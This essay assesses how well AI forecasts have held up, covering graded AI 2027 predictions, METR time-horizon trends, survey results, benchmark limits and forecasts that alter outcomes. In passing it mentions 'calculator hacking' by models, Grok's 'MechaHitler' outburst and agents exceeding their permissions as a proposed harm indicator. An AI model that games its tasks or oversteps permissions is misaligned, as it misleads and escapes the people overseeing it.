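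A plan can also pass every test because the scenarios leave out a future in which it would fail. CFG left out the case where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, in which a ban would have drawbacks and little benefit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that their scenarios don't cover every plausible future either.

Authors also cannot use this reply to defend claims about what will probably happen. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, begins by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. Readers who use it to decide how urgently to act are treating it as a forecast, and because it gives dates, they can check how well it has matched events.

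## How accurate the projections have been when capabilities change quickly

The AI Futures Project has twice scored *AI 2027* against what actually happened.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. For each measurable prediction, the group divided the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate. It then averaged the results by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given about 75%.

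Some predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's model, or 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph it published in 2025, which contained an error.

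The group also judged most of the scenario's verbal descriptions to be on pace. This is weaker evidence, because the group was grading its own forecasts and some descriptions, such as agents that are "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, were hard to get wrong.

In August 2026, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The estimate may have risen partly because the group changed the questions, dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the poor one for SWE-bench, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power.

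The first grading found that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, but that may have changed within the year. The scenario projected that this research would be going 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Those figures imply that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's schedule, although a capability index and the speed of research are different measures.

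Zvi thinks this puts events several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't check the result properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

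### Other forecasts that have come due

An AI Digest survey provides a larger set of scored forecasts. In it, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
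|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

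The median forecast was almost exact for two tests, too low for two others and too high for one. It was too low by nearly half for revenue and about three times too high for public concern.

Broader panels have mostly expected too little progress. Benchmark results have outpaced most of the LEAP panel's short-term forecasts. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Persuasion Tournament also expected too little when asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and AI did it in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's early questions and how much long-term risk they expected, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

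Enthusiasts, by contrast, have overestimated progress. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. The direction of the error seems to depend on who is forecasting, so no standard correction would fix every forecast.

The best evidence on longer periods comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where expertise didn't help. Tetlock's team chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance,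 an advantage that forecasters of AI harm don't have.

### Almost no forecasts of harm have come due

Most of these forecasts concern capability or money, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence about forecasts of harm. A 2021 blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, includes a forecast of harm that can now be checked. It predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as remarkably accurate overall.

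*AI 2027* made a second such forecast, that no chatbot would have an unprompted outburst in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project calls the "MechaHitler" episode, involving xAI's chatbot Grok, a possible counterexample, though users partly provoked it. The first forecast was too pessimistic and this one may have been too optimistic, but two forecasts are far too few to establish a bias.

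The AI Digest survey's questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings came closest to forecasting harm. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The rating also measures a hazard, so it can rise without anyone being harmed. Nobody could score a similar question about persuasion because OpenAI removed that category.

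LEAP's forecasts will take longer to score. The FBI should publish its figure for 2026 cybercrime losses in 2027, but the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, so nobody will know which forecast to score until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions about catastrophe cover periods ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100.

### How the starting year changes the projection

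METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure for projecting AI capability. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model can work alone.

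The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend starts. The growth figures below are calculated from those doubling times and are not METR's forecasts. The last column starts from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

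| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 1 year | In 3 years | Horizon in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | × 1.4 | × 3.6 | × 48 | About six weeks of work |
| 2023 | 131 days | × 1.6 | × 6.9 | × 330 | About 11 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | × 2.0 | × 17 | × 5,300 | About 14 years |

The fastest and slowest trends both fit the historical record, but after three years the fastest gives a horizon 110 times as long as the slowest. Even within METR's interval for the middle row, a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, the horizon could grow by a factor of about 110 to 1,200 over those three years.

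Projections also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its test suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although it compared mostly the same models. That change raises projected three-year growth from about 99-fold to 330-fold.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so trends that start in those years may overstate how fast the horizon will grow from now on.

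Whether the faster recent trend will last depends on its causes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, so the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share. By contrast, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. A forecaster has to choose between these accounts, and the choice affects the forecast more than any refinement of the measurements would.

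### Tests that run out of range

METR has warned since May 2026 on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. In January the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people take for five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

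A ceiling on scores usually makes a projection too low, because two models that solve everything get the same score even if one is far better. METR's horizons could instead be too high. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that errors in the estimated task lengths would tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 30% error moves the date of a milestone by about six weeks, and a 60% error moves it by about four months. In a projection over several years, these shifts are small compared with the effect of choosing a different trend.

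Flawed questions can also limit the score a model can reach. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder. That is about 82 problems, so a model that had never seen the expected answers could score at most about 84%. The forecasts of 85% and 88% were both above this limit, so they may have been too high even if the forecasters did not overestimate the models' abilities.

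METR has since extended its suite. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that they are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Adding only longer coding tasks would have raised the suite's upper limit without revealing this weakness.

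### Behaviour that past records lack

Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". They point out that regulators who worry that a new drug might damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so they need to estimate only how often it will happen. With AI, nobody has a complete list of the harms to look for.

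Calculator hacking is a small example. No one could have estimated its rate from records of models before GPT-5.1, and even once the behavior was known, Williams and colleagues underestimated its rate 21-fold.

This limit mostly biases totals downwards, since a harm that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum. Forecasters partly offset this bias when they keep counting old mistakes at the old rate after new models have stopped making them. For severe harms, the net bias is still probably downwards, because one new kind of disaster could outweigh the disappearance of many minor faults.

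### Capability, use and harm

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted test scores fairly well, but their $16 billion estimate for revenue was little more than half the actual figure. Revenue is a rough guide to how much people use AI, and therefore to exposure. If harm had been proportional to revenue, a forecaster who relied on that estimate would have underestimated harm by the same proportion.

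Forecasters can also overestimate harm by assuming that AI does as well in real work as on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of tasks AI can do, as projected from benchmarks, with data on how employees of two AI companies use AI. He estimates that AI can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. The benchmark projections are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

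The gap looks smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, at least four to eight times as long. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies, but it suggests that Naam's figures depend heavily on the 80% threshold. The right threshold depends on the harm, because an agent that works only occasionally may be enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times, but one that runs a company's payroll unsupervised must almost never fail.

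Naam also argues that real abilities are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but OpenAI's figures still show substantial growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task the agents could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier work.

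Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a computer screen than for software tasks. A forecast of fraud by agents that must click through banks' websites should not use the horizon for software tasks.

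The later steps towards harm are no easier to project. In the biology trial, access to language models did not clearly help novices. Survey estimates of the share of firms that have adopted AI range from 22% to 88%. Together, these cases do not show whether forecasts of harm are too high or too low overall, because equating test scores with real ability raises them and underestimating the growth of use lowers them.

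### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can lead developers to prevent the predicted harm. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of the model's capabilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The working time that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the attack.

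Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 20% if nobody intervenes. A company reads the forecast and delays a model, which cuts the chance to 5%. If no disaster follows, the forecast will look too pessimistic even if it was right. The forecaster could have included the chance of intervention in the forecast. If that chance is 40%, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 14%.

Forecasts of AI risk are too high if they ignore what companies or governments do to prevent harm that they can see coming and have reason to prevent. But a forecast of rapid progress might attract investment or lead a rival country to race, which would raise the risk. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so it is unknown whether publishing a forecast tends to make it too high or too low.

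The pauses so far are too short to explain large errors in long projections. If horizons double every 89 days, a two-week delay makes them about 10% shorter at any later date than they would have been without it. A six-month pause would make them about a quarter as long.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes their meaning clearer, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts if companies or governments slow development down. Anyone who uses them to estimate harm also has to estimate the probability of a slowdown, which the forecasts leave out.

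### Ways to limit the error

Revising forecasts often helps because the trends have less time to diverge between revisions. In the table of doubling times, the fastest trend exceeds the slowest by a factor of 1.5 after three months, about 5 after a year and 110 after three years. A forecaster who looks only three months ahead can choose the wrong trend and still make only a small error. But that forecaster can't say much about total harm over ten years, which someone drafting a law may need to know.

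Revising forecasts also works only if each revision is large enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found her forecasts for 2026 much too conservative about a month after making them. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described what was happening. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should make that revision now.

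Using several models can show which assumptions matter. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Each method extrapolates a different trend: METR's time horizons, the leading company's revenue, or the speedup AI gives programmers. All three gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo, but this is weaker support than it seems because the methods share one underlying model of progress and the project's team chose the inputs. The team admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

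A simple version of the third method shows how much the inputs matter. It assumes that the part of the speedup that AI adds, which is the speedup minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speedup of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20 for the automated coder. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The wait falls to 13 months if the current speedup is 4, as an internal Anthropic survey suggested, and rises to 44 months if it is 1.04, roughly his lower bound.

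Forecasters usually respond to such uncertainty by widening their intervals. For *AI 2027*, the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Eli Lifland, another co-author, chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He now thinks 2030 was the closer estimate. Brendan Halstead makes a comparable adjustment to the current model, lowering the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Both adjustments move the forecast later instead of widening it on both sides. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that the milestone could also arrive earlier than forecast.

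Leading indicators can show sooner which trend is stronger. OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks are a good indicator because they come from ordinary work, but they measure capability rather than harm, and the companies decide what to publish. A useful indicator for harm might be the number of times per task that agents exceed their permissions, measured monthly and including attempts that do no damage.

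Forecasters can also state in advance what would make them abandon a projection. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this in grading a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Forecasters could do the same for the projection that cybercrime losses will grow 27% a year, which implies about $27 billion for 2026. They might agree now to discard it if the FBI reports less than $23 billion or more than $31 billion. This wouldn't make the projection more accurate, but it would stop them from explaining away a miss. It seems the easiest of the remedies to adopt, yet few of the forecasts of harm include it.

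### Whether long projections are worth making

Some decisions can't wait for reliable forecasts. A new law or set of tests can take years to prepare, so someone has to guess what AI will be like by then. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defends *AI 2027* with the usual argument that scenarios can be useful without being likely. Kokotajlo's 2021 post shows that a forecast can sometimes get the broad direction right several years ahead.

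Like a scenario, a long projection is most useful when every plausible trend leads to the same decision. Even the slowest of METR's three trends implies a time horizon of about 250 hours by late 2028, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's test suite could measure reliably this spring. Evaluators therefore need much harder tests whichever trend continues, and the projection would be useful even if its 2028 figure turned out to be wrong by a factor of ten.

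The same projection misleads when the decision depends on the exact figure. An insurer setting a price for 2028 would reach very different answers from 48-fold and 5,300-fold growth. Averaging the two would not help, because the larger number would almost entirely determine the result. Dates cause similar problems, and Zvi warns equally against plans that fail if the crucial events happen in 2027 and plans that fail if they don't.

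Naam objects that a smooth chart of test results encourages people to treat a benchmark as a measure of what AI does in the world. For forecasts of cumulative harm, this is a more serious problem than an error in the capability trend, which forecasters can correct within months as new models appear. An error in the assumed link between capability and harm may go uncorrected for years, because so few forecasts of harm have reached their target dates.
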